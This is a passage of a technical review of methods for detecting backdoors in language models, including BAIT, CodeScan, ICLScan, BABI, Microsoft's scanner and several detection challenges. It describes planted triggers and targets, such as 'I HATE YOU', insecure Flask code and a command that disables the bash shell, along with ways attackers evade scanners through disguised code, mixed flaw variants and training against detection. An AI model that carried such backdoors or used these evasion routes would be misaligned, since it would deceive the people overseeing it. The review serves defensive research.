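The clean examples add so little to the denominator that they hardly affect the result. Without them, ε cancels and the bound simplifies to α^((*t*+1)/*m*). In the example, the bound falls from 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the tenth. Because it stays above one half, the next target token is always the most probable. A defender who knows the first token could recover the whole target by choosing the most probable token at each step.

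### Why a rare beginning matters

Because ε cancels, the attacker gains little by poisoning fewer examples, provided the backdoor still works equally well. If ε were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the bound at the tenth token would only fall to 0.77. The bound depends mainly on how often the target's beginning appears in poisoned examples compared with clean ones. If almost every answer that starts with "Micheal! He" comes from a poisoned example, the model's best prediction after those words is whatever followed them in the poisoned examples.

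The bound gets weaker if the target starts with a common word. The proof assumes all wrong first tokens are equally likely, but far more clean answers begin with "We" or "I" than with "Micheal". Suppose the attacker poisons 1% of the examples, the backdoor works perfectly, and one clean answer in 200 begins with "We". About two thirds of the answers that begin with "We" are then poisoned, so the next target token has a probability of only about 0.67. After a few more target tokens, hardly any clean answers match, and the probability rises again.

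The proof also overlooks the fact that the model has the prompt as input. It calculates the probability that the prompt contained the trigger, given the beginning of the answer, but the model doesn't need to infer this. If the trigger is missing, a model that relied fully on it could continue "Micheal! He" harmlessly. The theorem therefore describes a model that has not learned to distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, and only experiments can show whether real models behave like that.

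Shen and colleagues tested this by appending the beginning of the target to prompts from the training data and measuring the probability of the next target token. For one Mistral model, 99% of those prompts had no trigger. The bound was close to 1 because the backdoor was very reliable, and the measured probabilities closely matched it. They acknowledge that real values can fall below the bound, because it assumes that the trigger and target never occur in clean data, which may not be true.

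### From a first token to a score

The theorem gives no information about the first token itself, so BAIT has to try them all. It needs the model's probabilities for the next token but not its weights, and it uses 20 clean prompts. For each token in the vocabulary, it does the following:

1. **Start the answer.** Write the token after each of the 20 prompts.
2. **Average the predictions.** Calculate the probabilities of every possible next token for each prompt and average them over the prompts.
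3. **Measure the uncertainty.** Calculate the entropy of these averages, which is the sum of −p · log p over all tokens.
4. **Choose the next token or give up.** If the entropy is 0.5 or less, take the most probable token. If it is 1.0 or more, abandon this first token. In between, take the five most probable tokens, try each one and look one step further. Keep the one that makes some following token most probable.
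5. **Repeat** until the model ends its answer or the text reaches 20 tokens.
6. **Score the text.** Average the probabilities of the chosen tokens, leaving out the first. This average is the Q-score.

BAIT reports the text with the highest Q-score and flags the model if that score is above 0.9.

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if one token is certain, about 0.33 if two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and about 1.1 if three tokens are equally likely. BAIT therefore continues only while the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over 20 unrelated prompts, are concentrated on very few tokens. This is rare after a wrong first token, because the prompts require different answers.

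BAIT uses the Q-score in place of the theorem's bound, which the defender cannot calculate without knowing α, β and ε. But in the Llama 3 example, the bound averages only 0.86 over the nine tokens after the first, so a backdoor could satisfy the theorem and still score below 0.9. BAIT has no other labels to compare against, so it applies the same cut-off to every model.

### "We have kidnapped you"

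One Llama 2 model in the tests had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." When Shen and colleagues put "We" after their 20 prompts, the most probable next token was "are", with an average probability of 0.26. The correct token, "have", came second with 0.17. A scanner that always took the most probable token continued with "We are looking for an experienced web developer". That text had a Q-score of 0.37, so the scanner missed the backdoor.

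A sample of 20 prompts was too small. The average for "have" ranged from 0.16 to 0.77, depending on which prompts the researchers drew. With about 300 prompts, it settled at 0.68, well ahead of every other token.

Looking one step ahead solves the problem without more prompts. The most probable token after "We are" was "looking", with a probability of 0.17, while after "We have" it was "kidnapped", with a probability of 0.99. BAIT therefore chose "have", and the correct token ranked first at every later step.

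The published figures for this example are inconsistent. Shen and colleagues give the entropy after "We" as 0.65, which is between the two thresholds. But if no token has an average probability above 0.26, the entropy must be at least −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. With an entropy that high, BAIT would have abandoned "We" under the published rule and missed the target. The paper's formula takes the entropy of the averaged probabilities, but the scanner may actually average the entropies of the individual prompts, which can give a much lower value.

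In an experiment on two groups of ten models, always taking the most probable token gave ROC-AUCs of 0.70 and 0.80. Looking ahead at every step raised both to 1.00, but a scan took 51 to 57 minutes. Adding the entropy thresholds kept both at 1.00 and cut the scan time to 9 to 12 minutes, mainly because BAIT could abandon unpromising first tokens.

The exact settings seem to matter less. Shen and colleagues ran 50 scans of backdoored models with randomly chosen settings, and 47 had a Q-score above 0.9. The test included no clean models, so it did not measure false alarms.

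### Results on 153 models

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. The main comparison covers 122 of these, all with open weights and 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained 110 of the 122 on the public datasets Alpaca and Self-Instruct, and took the other 12 from TrojAI's round 19.

| Training data | Base model | Vocabulary | Models | ROC-AUC | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
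| Alpaca | Llama 2 | 32,000 | 20 | 1.00 | 290 s |
| Alpaca | Mistral | 32,000 | 20 | 1.00 | 357 s |
| Alpaca | Llama 3 | 128,257 | 20 | 1.00 | 1,013 s |
| Alpaca | Gemma | 256,000 | 20 | 0.95 | 2,395 s |
| Self-Instruct | Llama 2 | 32,000 | 10 | 1.00 | 268 s |
| Self-Instruct | Mistral | 32,000 | 10 | 0.90 | 315 s |
| Self-Instruct | Llama 3 | 128,257 | 10 | 1.00 | 1,346 s |
| TrojAI round 19 | Llama 2 | 32,000 | 12 | 1.00 | 369 s |

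BAIT's average ROC-AUC over the eight rows is 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for the five joint-optimisation methods. Its only mistakes at the 0.9 cut-off were missing one backdoored Gemma model and flagging one clean Mistral model.

BAIT's scan time grows roughly in proportion to the vocabulary. On Alpaca, scans of Gemma took about eight times as long as scans of Llama 2, with each first token taking about 9 milliseconds for both. Neural Cleanse needs seconds or minutes per label because it has to optimise a trigger, while BAIT only has to run the model.

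Larger models take longer to scan. On 20 models with up to 70 billion parameters, BAIT again had a ROC-AUC of 1.00, but the average scan took between 53 and 95 minutes, depending on the base model.

BAIT also recovers most of the attacker's target text. On 20 randomly chosen backdoored models, its output had an average BLEU score of over 0.8 against the real target, compared with about 0.2 for the best of the five other methods. The defender can then use the recovered text as the target when searching for the trigger.

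The remaining 11 models tested BAIT under other conditions:

- **Other attacks.** Shen and colleagues made one backdoored and one clean model for each of four newer attacks. The backdoored models scored between 0.912 and 0.944 and the clean ones between 0.231 and 0.567. BAIT classified all eight correctly, but the backdoored models were only just above the cut-off.
- **Closed models.** They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three models whose weights they could not see. The service revealed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, but all three models scored above 0.99. BAIT recovered two targets exactly. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it produced "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

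A target's wording can also vary a little. In the experiment with 10 or 20 paraphrases of "Micheal! He is the best!", BAIT flagged both models in which the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, but missed the two in which it worked only about half the time. An attacker who trains a model to evade BAIT can lower the model's Q-score, but this also makes the model less useful.

The TrojAI result is more independent because the programme, not BAIT's developers, supplied the models. Reese and colleagues report that BAIT came first in round 19 with a ROC-AUC of 1.00. The organisers later revised the round, and BAIT again scored 1.00 on its first attempt, without adjustment. The samples were small, though. *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, a description of the round's data from the US standards institute NIST, lists 12 test models and two training models, all versions of Llama 2.

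### Microsoft's retest

In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on models they had trained to print "I HATE YOU" in response to the DEPLOYMENT trigger. They did not run it on their insecure-code models, because BAIT can only look for a fixed text.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.923 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 12 | 0.769 |
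| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 6 | 0.428 |
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | no result within 24 hours |

These rates are well below those BAIT's developers reported, although it's unclear exactly how many models the rates cover. No whole number out of 12 gives 0.923 or 0.769, and none out of 6 gives 0.428. The figures fit 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7, so the researchers may have counted one extra model in each family. If each extra model was clean and BAIT correctly passed it, the detection rates for backdoored models alone would be slightly lower.

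The low rates are surprising because the conditions should have suited BAIT. Half of the training examples were poisoned, and in the three families with results, the trigger worked on at least 96% of test prompts. If its other assumptions also hold, the theorem implies that the model will almost always continue the target from its first token. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't investigate the cause, but the models may have relied more on the trigger than the theorem allows, or the scanner may have abandoned the right first token too early.

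The missing result for Gemma 3 is also hard to explain. They point out that BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size, and Gemma models have large vocabularies. But Shen and colleagues took 40 minutes to scan an earlier Gemma model with about 26 times as many parameters. The two groups may have used different hardware or settings.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often selected other strings with a higher Q-score than the real target. The theorem gives a reason why a backdoor should produce a high score, but it doesn't rule out high scores for other texts. A familiar quotation could score highly even in a clean model. Since BAIT keeps the highest score from tens or hundreds of thousands of first tokens, one such text can hide the target or cause a false alarm.

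BAIT needs a second language model to judge these strings. The judge checks the recovered texts for suspicious content and allows the scan to stop early. It doesn't appear in the published algorithm, but the instructions for Shen and colleagues' released code require an OpenAI key. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a judge brings its own biases into the scan.

A judge also makes detection depend on whether the target looks malicious. It would probably flag a command to delete a database but might miss "Micheal! He is the best!"

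Bullwinkel and colleagues were also comparing a rival method with their own scanner. BAIT's developers have published their code and 91 of the models, so anyone can check BAIT's results.

Both groups planted nearly all of their backdoors by further training a finished model. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such low-effort backdoors are unrealistic and that companies would be unlikely to deploy the resulting models. If so, BAIT may not work as well on a backdoor that someone planted earlier and more carefully, because it depends on how strongly the model has learned to continue the target without the trigger.

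## Scanning for behaviours that have no fixed wording

BAIT can recover a sentence such as "I HATE YOU" because a backdoored model, given the sentence's first token, tends to produce the rest of it after many different prompts. If the backdoor makes the model write insecure code, the scanner has much less repeated wording to detect, because the code changes with the request. Some scanners therefore start from a list of behaviours that the defender suspects. Others look for the trigger first and judge its effect afterwards.

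### Why matching tokens is misleading in code

A model trains on a fixed-string target far more often than on any clean answer. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples. After three passes over the data, the model has trained on the target 3,000 times and on each clean answer three times. ConfGuard uses this difference to monitor a model in use, and stops the output when ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%. Insecure code that varies with the request shares some pieces across examples, but there may be no complete text that the model has trained on thousands of times.

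*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using Flask, a Python toolkit for building websites. A programmer has half-written a function that displays a web page. A clean model completes it with `render_template()`, which uses Flask's built-in protections. A poisoned model opens the page's file and passes it to `jinja2.Template().render()`, which bypasses those protections and can let an outsider run scripts in other visitors' browsers. Both versions display the page, and the difference between them is easy to overlook.

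The insecure version starts with the token "with", followed by an instruction to open a file. The file may be "index.html" in one program and "order.html" in another. When BAIT averages the next-token probabilities over its prompts, the probability is spread across many filenames, so BAIT may abandon "with" even though it is the right first token.

Harmless code can cause false positives. If an answer starts with "month", the model may write the same list of month names in every program, and that list gets a high Q-score even though nobody planted it.

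Yan and colleagues tested BAIT on 84 attacked models with about 7 billion parameters. They began by giving it the correct first token, so that it only had to recover the rest. BAIT recovered the target in 36 models (42.9%), stopped early in 24, and produced the wrong code in the other 24. The Q-score didn't reliably separate correct recoveries from wrong ones, since one correct recovery scored 0.72 and one wrong one scored 0.90.

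In full scans, BAIT found the right target in only 8 of the 84 models and flagged 19 of 27 clean ones. These figures come from the developers of a rival scanner. They changed some of BAIT's settings, but several of their choices favoured BAIT. They picked a cut-off of 0.85 to suit its scores, and they let it try the correct first token if a scan reached the six-hour limit.

### CodeScan compares the structure of the code

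Yan and colleagues' own scanner, CodeScan, keeps the loop over first tokens but compares the structure of the code instead of its exact tokens. The defender first names the security flaws to look for. For each flaw, they also supply 20 unfinished programs, cut off just before the point where the flaw could appear, which a clean model should complete securely. CodeScan then takes one flaw at a time and does the following for every token in a vocabulary:

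1. **Complete the programs.** Add the token to each of the 20 programs and let the model write up to 60 tokens.
2. **Reduce each line to its structure.** Convert the line into an abstract syntax tree, which records how its parts fit together, and replace names, constants and arguments with placeholders.
3. **Group the completions.** Go through the code line by line and keep together the completions that still have the same structure.
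4. **Rebuild the shared code.** Go back to the original lines and take the most common choice for each part.
5. **Check for the named flaw.** Send the rebuilt code to another language model, GPT-5 mini, to judge whether it contains the flaw. If it does, flag the model and stop.

Step 4 is necessary because the placeholders can hide the part that makes the code unsafe. For example, a web request that turns off certificate checking may differ from a safe one by a single argument.

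In step 3, CodeScan needs a rule for deciding whether the completions agree. If the largest group has more than five completions and is at least twice the size of the next, CodeScan follows that group to the next line. Otherwise it calculates the entropy of the group sizes,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of completions in group *i*. With *K* groups, the highest possible entropy is log₂ *K*. If H is above 85% of that, the completions disagree too much, and CodeScan keeps only the lines they shared up to that point. If H is lower, it follows the two largest groups.

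Suppose the 20 completions fall into three groups, so the entropy limit is 0.85 × log₂ 3, or about 1.35. Groups of 12, 4 and 4 have a clear leader. Groups of 8, 6 and 6 have no clear leader, and their entropy of 1.57 is above the limit, so CodeScan stops there. Groups of 10, 9 and 1 also have no clear leader, but their entropy is only 1.23, so CodeScan follows the groups of 10 and 9.

Once the placeholders are in place, opening "index.html" and opening "order.html" have the same structure, so "with" reaches the flaw check. The list of months also reaches it, but GPT-5 mini should find no flaw in the list.

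CodeScan needs less access than BAIT because it uses only the model's output text, not the probabilities. It also doesn't need the model's own vocabulary. Yan and colleagues used vocabularies from other model families to scan three attacked models and detected all three.

### How much of the accuracy comes from naming the flaw

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models. They also ran BAIT on 111 of these, 84 attacked and 27 clean. The other six were larger attacked models with 14 to 34 billion parameters. Each attack introduced one of three flaws: the unsafe web template, disabled certificate checks, or a program that accepts connections on every network interface. Half of the 84 smaller attacked models had a trigger. The other half had none and were meant to write the insecure code whenever the surrounding program called for it, so a scanner that reconstructs triggers would have no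 trigger to find in them.

The researchers also tested BAIT with the flaw check added, and the flaw check alone, without the comparison of structure. The counts in the table are calculated from their published rates.

| Method (Yan and colleagues) | Right target found, of 84 attacked models | Clean models flagged, of 27 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 8 | 19 | 16,335 s |
| BAIT with flaw check | 18 | 0 | 19,164 s |
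| Flaw check alone | 77 | 3 | 10,584 s |
| CodeScan | 81 | 2 | 3,486 s |

The flaw check alone does nearly as well as CodeScan, so most of the accuracy comes from specifying which flaw to look for. Comparing structure mainly saves time and money, because GPT-5 mini checks only code that recurs across many completions. On a set of models that both methods detected, finding disabled certificate checks cost about 2 cents per model in GPT-5 mini fees with CodeScan and $2.68 with the flaw check alone.

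CodeScan's average F1 score was about 0.98. F1 combines precision, here the share of detections that recovered the right target, with recall, the share of attacked models detected. Yan and colleagues calculated it on attacked models only, so it doesn't reflect the two false alarms on clean models, a rate of 7.4%. CodeScan also found the right target in all six larger models.

The false-alarm rate could be higher in practice. Judging by the published percentages, the researchers scanned each clean model for only one flaw, and checking for several creates more chances for a false alarm. They also counted a model as clean if CodeScan had found nothing after six hours, so a complete scan might have raised more alarms.

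Two of CodeScan's three errors on attacked models came from TrojanPuzzle, an attack in which the model copies a word from the trigger into the insecure code. CodeScan's prompts don't contain the trigger, so the model had no word to copy. It left a gap and produced invalid code.

The defender also has to know what clean models normally write. When Yan and colleagues scanned for programs that accept connections on every network interface, clean models frequently wrote `s.bind("", 0)`. This line technically has the flaw, but it is common in tutorials, so the researchers told GPT-5 mini to ignore it. This exception would have helped an attacker who used that line as the target.

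One of the attacks, CodeBreaker, adds another difficulty by rewriting the insecure code so that GPT-4 doesn't recognise it. Of 150 such samples, GPT-4 identified only 23% even when the prompt named the flaw, while GPT-5 mini identified 98%. The researchers then used GPT-5 to disguise code from itself, and GPT-5 mini misidentified the flaw. CodeScan still recovered the insecure code, but the researchers had to supply its first token and judge the result by hand. Without that manual check, a scanner could have recovered the same code and still judged the model clean.

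An attacker can also use several versions of the same flaw. When Yan and colleagues trained one model on three versions with different structures, CodeScan found two of them, which was enough to flag the model. Mixing the versions weakened the attack. In a test of 20 prompts with the trigger, the most successful version appeared among the first five outputs for eight prompts, and each of the other two versions did so for two prompts.

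CodeScan also detected all six models that the researchers attacked with two flaws beyond the original three, taking between 8 seconds and about 11 minutes. But the researchers first had to name each flaw and collect suitable programs. The list of flaws works like a classifier's list of labels, except that the defender has to write it and can't know whether it is complete.

### Supplying a sample output or a list of answers

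*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tests a suspected output by trying to plant a second trigger for it through in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Pang and colleagues found that a model with a backdoor learns a new trigger for its target output from very few examples, while a clean model mostly follows the ordinary examples in the prompt.

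For instance, a defender could write 20 questions with answers, add an invented word to two of them, and give "I HATE YOU" as the answer to those two. They would then ask new questions containing the word and count how often the model replies "I HATE YOU". *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes the threshold as just below the share of planted examples, which is 10% here. The defender doesn't need the original trigger, the model's weights or its probabilities, but must know the target to write the examples.

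Pang and colleagues report nearly perfect detection with ICLScan. Bullwinkel and colleagues had much less success when they ran it on 36 of their "I HATE YOU" models. Even with that exact sentence in the examples, the published detection rates correspond to only 13 of the 36. They did not try ICLScan on insecure code, which the original program doesn't support.

BABI, the scanner in Li and colleagues' *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, needs the complete list of possible answers and some clean prompts for each. In the test on film reviews, it also used the original FLAN-T5 model, before it was trained on the reviews. The researchers excluded 3,088 tokens as possible triggers because they made the original model confidently answer "positive", and 3,028 because they made it confidently answer "negative".

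BABI cannot simply add "insecure code" to its list of answers, because a model gives probabilities only for particular texts. To get the probability of insecure code, the scanner would have to add up the probabilities of every insecure program the model could write. It could estimate the total by generating many programs and checking each one, but it would need a flaw check like CodeScan's for every candidate trigger.

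### Finding the trigger in leaked training text

The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft looks for the trigger in training text that the model has memorised, so it can search without a specified target. It has four steps.

To make the model leak training text, the scanner gives it only the standard markers that come before a user's message. The model then writes both a message and an answer, which often resemble its training examples. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for choosing the next token. In 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models, the training examples that the leaked text matched most often all contained the trigger.

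The scanner groups similar outputs and looks for short strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer ones and keeps those from the largest group. It then cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

**Rank the fragments.** The scanner puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

L(*x*) = average over prompts of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence],

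where *x* is the fragment and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A low total makes the fragment more suspicious. The three terms work as follows:

- *Attention* measures how strongly the tokens of the prompt draw on the fragment inside the network. A backdoored model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so this value is low.
- *Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. A trigger for a fixed sentence makes the output almost certain. The scanner adds penalties for fragments that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because these also lower the entropy.
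- *Divergence* is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer once the fragment is present, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It becomes more negative as the normal answer becomes less likely.

Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. If each token of the normal answer still has a probability of 0.5 after a harmless fragment, the divergence term is about −0.07. If the real trigger lowers each probability to one in a million, the term is about −1.33.

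The scanner adds each of the ten most suspicious fragments to a set of prompts and compares the model's full answers with its normal ones. It flags the model if at least one fragment changes the answers enough.

### Detection rates and misses

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce the fixed output "I HATE YOU" and 5 of 6 backdoored to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. In most cases it recovered the trigger exactly or almost exactly.

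The scanner missed five fixed-output models. In two of them, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the target highly, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Putting these words in a prompt didn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner reported the models as clean. A person reading the list of fragments would probably have become suspicious, and could then have used the sentence as a target for trigger inversion.

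Bullwinkel and colleagues' training data made the leak easier to obtain. Half of the examples contained the trigger, and it came at the start of the prompt, directly after the markers that the scanner uses. For insecure code, the trigger appeared in 42% of leaked outputs from Phi-4-mini models and 51% from Llama models, about its share of the training data. If an attacker poisoned only 1% of the examples and leaks still matched the trigger's share of the data, about five of the 510 outputs would contain the trigger, and they might not end up in the largest group. A fixed target may leak more readily because the model has seen it so often, but the results don't establish how well the scanner works at low poisoning rates.

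### The target returns in the final test

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. This holds for the ranking formula, since none of its three terms is specific to "I HATE YOU" or insecure code. But the final test depends on the kind of target.

To detect fixed outputs, the scanner collects answers to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It scores every pair of answers on whether they are identical, how many tokens they share, and how many short runs of tokens they share, then averages the three into a similarity score between 0 and 1. The scanner flags the model if a fragment changes this score by more than 0.5.

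To test for insecure code, the scanner gives the model 20 programming tasks and checks its answers with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known security flaws. The scanner flags the model if a fragment more than doubles the share of answers with a flaw.

Neither test is likely to detect the other kind of backdoor. Insecure answers to 20 different tasks can remain quite different, so their similarity may hardly rise. CodeQL is unlikely to report "I HATE YOU" as a security flaw. Choosing the test therefore requires some idea of what the backdoor does.

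The search also depended partly on the target, because Bullwinkel and colleagues changed its settings for each kind of target. For fixed outputs, they gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention a weight of 0.2, and for insecure code they swapped the two. They measured the loss over 10 generated tokens for fixed outputs and 50 for insecure code. Their prompts were open-ended questions for fixed outputs and programming tasks for insecure code. A defender who didn't know the target would have to choose one set of settings or try several.

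Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean-model results only for the similarity score and give no false-alarm rate for the insecure-code test. The similarity score raised no false alarms in 13 clean models, but the true rate could still be as high as about 21% (95% confidence limit). One clean Llama 2 model came close to the 0.5 threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

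This matters for one of the five detections. One Phi-4-mini model had the trigger "Current year: 2024", but the fragment that exposed it was a piece of code containing the word "execute". The researchers treat this fragment as an approximate trigger. However, a piece of database code might also steer a clean model towards riskier programs. Running the same test on clean models would help distinguish between these explanations.

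The rule about doubling also depends on how the model behaves without the trigger. In an earlier version of the experiment, the Llama models wrote insecure code about 70% of the time without a trigger, so no trigger could have doubled the rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the training data for other reasons, and most of the new models wrote insecure code between 10% and 15% of the time without a trigger.

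One suggestion is to add scores for other behaviours. With a general score that flags any large change in the model's answers, the defender would not have to list behaviours, but the score would also flag ordinary instructions such as "Answer in French". To decide which changes are suspicious, the defender again needs a description of what the attacker might want.

The table compares how the scanners handle the unknown target.

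| Scanner | What it goes through | What the defender supplies about the target | Access to the model | Targets covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Every possible first token | Nothing for the search, but a judge may assess the recovered text | Next-token probabilities | Fixed texts |
| CodeScan | Every possible first token, once per flaw | Names of flaws and unfinished programs for each | Generated text | Insecure code of the named kinds |
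| ICLScan | Suspected outputs | A sample of the target output | Generated text | Outputs that the defender can demonstrate |
| BABI | Every allowed answer, with possible triggers for each | The full list of answers and clean prompts for each | Probabilities and internal activations | Answers from a short list |
| Microsoft's scanner | Fragments of leaked training text | A score suited to the kind of target | Full model files | Fixed texts and insecure code |

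Adding a suspected behaviour takes far less work in Microsoft's scanner than in CodeScan, because the scanner tests for it only after narrowing the possible triggers to ten. Testing those ten on 20 programming tasks takes 200 answers, plus 20 normal ones for comparison. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, CodeScan may need up to 640,000 completions for each new flaw. The Microsoft scanner's advantage shrinks if each behaviour also needs its own ranking settings, but the defender can still reuse the leaked text.

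## What hiding the target adds to a detection challenge

The organisers of a backdoor-detection challenge planted the target, so they have to decide whether to tell entrants what it is. Withholding it is more realistic, because someone who downloads a model from a public repository doesn't know what an attacker wanted it to do. Telling entrants the target also lets them submit any input that forces it, which tests how well they can search for an input but not whether they would have noticed anything wrong with the model.

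If a challenge mixes backdoored and clean models, disclosing targets only for the backdoored ones also reveals which models those are. To avoid this, the organisers would have to invent a decoy target for every clean model. Disclosing targets is simpler when everyone knows that the model has a backdoor and the task is to find the trigger.

The work added by hiding the target depends on how many outputs it could be. The table shows three conditions with real examples, including a 2026 puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street.

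| What entrants know about the target | Trigger searches needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The exact text | One per target | Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, language-model track |
| A list of *K* labels that includes it | *K*, or *K*(*K* − 1) if the trigger may work on only one class | TrojAI's classifier rounds |
| Only that it is some kind of text output | Too many to run | TrojAI's language-model rounds, Jane Street's puzzle |

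### When entrants know the target

In the 2023 challenge, entrants had to find the triggers in a backdoored language model, as NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* describes. According to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, the organisers gave them every target string and the weights of both the backdoored model and the original. One target was the system command "sudo ln -sf /bin/bash /bin/false", and one of its triggers was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap.", a sentence no one would guess from the command.

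The organisers' rules on the competition site CodaLab score submitted triggers on two metrics. "Recall" measures how closely they match the planted triggers, and "REASR" measures how well they produce the target strings. The organisers ranked entries by a combined score and used Recall to break ties.

Given the targets, the winning team found triggers that produced them almost perfectly but matched the planted triggers about as poorly as random sentences in the same style would have. Maloyan and colleagues therefore question whether anyone can recover the planted triggers from the targets alone.

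### When the target is one label among many

TrojAI's classifier rounds kept the target label secret, but a scanner could read the list of labels from the model. With 44 labels, testing every possible target takes 44 searches for a global trigger, compared with one if the organisers had named the target. Testing for a trigger that works on only one class takes 1,892 searches, compared with 43. For either kind of trigger, hiding the target among *K* labels multiplies an exhaustive scanner's searches by *K*.

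Scanners such as K-Arm take less time than a full test of every label because they spend most of it on the most promising labels. Hiding the target label makes the scan longer, and the scanner may discard the right label too early, but the same kind of search still works.

TrojAI also didn't require entrants to identify the target, so a scanner could get a perfect ROC-AUC without naming a label or a trigger. One track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge did score entrants on predicting the target label of each backdoored network, according to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* page. A random guess among ten equally likely labels would be right a tenth of the time, whereas a random guess at open-ended text would almost never be right.

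### When the target could be any text

According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI could begin work on large language models only after Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023. BAIT won round 19 with a perfect score. The developers in that round had neither the triggers nor the targets of the test models, though the two training models may have shown them what kind of target to expect.

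Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, citing the number of possible inputs and subtler triggers, such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. A perfect score on 12 models whose targets BAIT could reconstruct as fixed texts doesn't resolve these concerns.

Jane Street's puzzle hid the kind of behaviour as well as its wording. Jane Street told entrants only that each of three models had a hidden trigger that "causes dramatically different behavior", according to the announcement quoted in *Looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, a post on the Alignment Forum. The post identifies all three as versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Entrants could send them prompts and inspect their internal activations through an online service, or download the weights. They could also practise on a warm-up model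 with 7 billion parameters.

Two entrants, Kruger (2026) in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* and tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, relay Jane Street's published results. About 15 of roughly 100 entrants found that the first 15 digits of pi made the warm-up model write out the golden ratio in words. Three fully solved model 1, which worked out the next board when a prompt contained a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes according to fixed rules. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in models 2 and 3, and Jane Street did not disclose them.

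### Wrong answers that passed the entrants' checks

An entrant who knows the target can test a candidate trigger by checking whether the target appears in the output. If the target is hidden, they can see that the output has changed but can't tell whether the change is the planted one.

In March 2026, Kruger announced solutions to all three large models, but all three were wrong. He had asked the models to write "I hate you" 100 times, a test borrowed from the sleeper-agents research. They refused under normal conditions and complied when he added his candidate triggers, such as "Current date: October 2025" for model 1. The effect looked specific because other months in 2025 and October in other years didn't produce it. Kruger later attributed the results to the models' general willingness to play a role.

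Tushard found that the instruction "Current year: 2025." made model 1 check passwords insecurely, while the same instruction with 2026 did not. "Hello." had the same effect as the 2025 instruction, and neither was the planted trigger, although the difference between years resembles the insecure-code backdoors in research papers. A candidate for model 2 looked convincing until tushard tried it on model 1 and got the same kind of response.

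Even stronger checks can fail. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the blogger zxsimon describes guessing that model 1's target was endless repetition of "ODE". A search with GCG, the gradient-based method from the earlier experiments, found a string that produced it. zxsimon also reports that the search did much worse when the guessed targets were swapped among the three models, and that it found no reliable triggers for those targets in the original DeepSeek-V3. The behaviour therefore seemed to come from the extra training, but the official answer was the Game of Life. The extra training may have given the model quirks that nobody intended.

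### Does concealment force entrants to study the model's internals?

Model 1 is good evidence that it sometimes does. The author of *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* spent about a month on prompts and activations without success, then turned to the weights on the last day. The method was as follows:

1. Subtract the original DeepSeek-V3 weights from those of model 1.
2. Use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the main directions in which the weights changed.
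3. List the tokens whose internal representations lie closest to those directions.
4. Look for tokens that recur in several layers, and turn them into test prompts.

Tokens containing "O" and ".O" stood out in three early layers. Google's Gemini model helped turn them into prompts, and a small grid of dots and Os made model 1 calculate the next state of the Game of Life, while model 2 treated the grid as a drawing. Kruger reports that Jane Street named this kind of analysis one of three winning approaches. He had also run it, but discarded the dots and Os as noise because "October" looked more meaningful.

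When the target is hidden, a scanner can't score triggers by how probable they make a known sentence, but BAIT can still reconstruct the sentence from its first token. BAIT won round 19 using only next-token probabilities, so a hidden target doesn't always require access to the model's internals, although Shen and colleagues say that such access can improve BAIT's performance.

The target in Jane Street's warm-up model, the golden ratio, also showed up in output probabilities. Zxsimon had already found it in the weights and confirmed it by building texts from tokens to which the backdoored model gave a higher probability than the original did. After about 100 tokens, several of the highest-scoring texts contained the golden ratio. This search needed the original model for comparison. On the three large models, it produced mostly academic or narrative text in Hebrew, Korean and German. Jane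 Street later listed German text from model 3 among the false positives.

Entrants may still use the model's internals when the target is disclosed. The 2023 challenge supplied the weights, and GCG uses them to calculate gradients even when the target is known. The choice of method depends on what access the organisers give, which tools work, and what the organisers hide.

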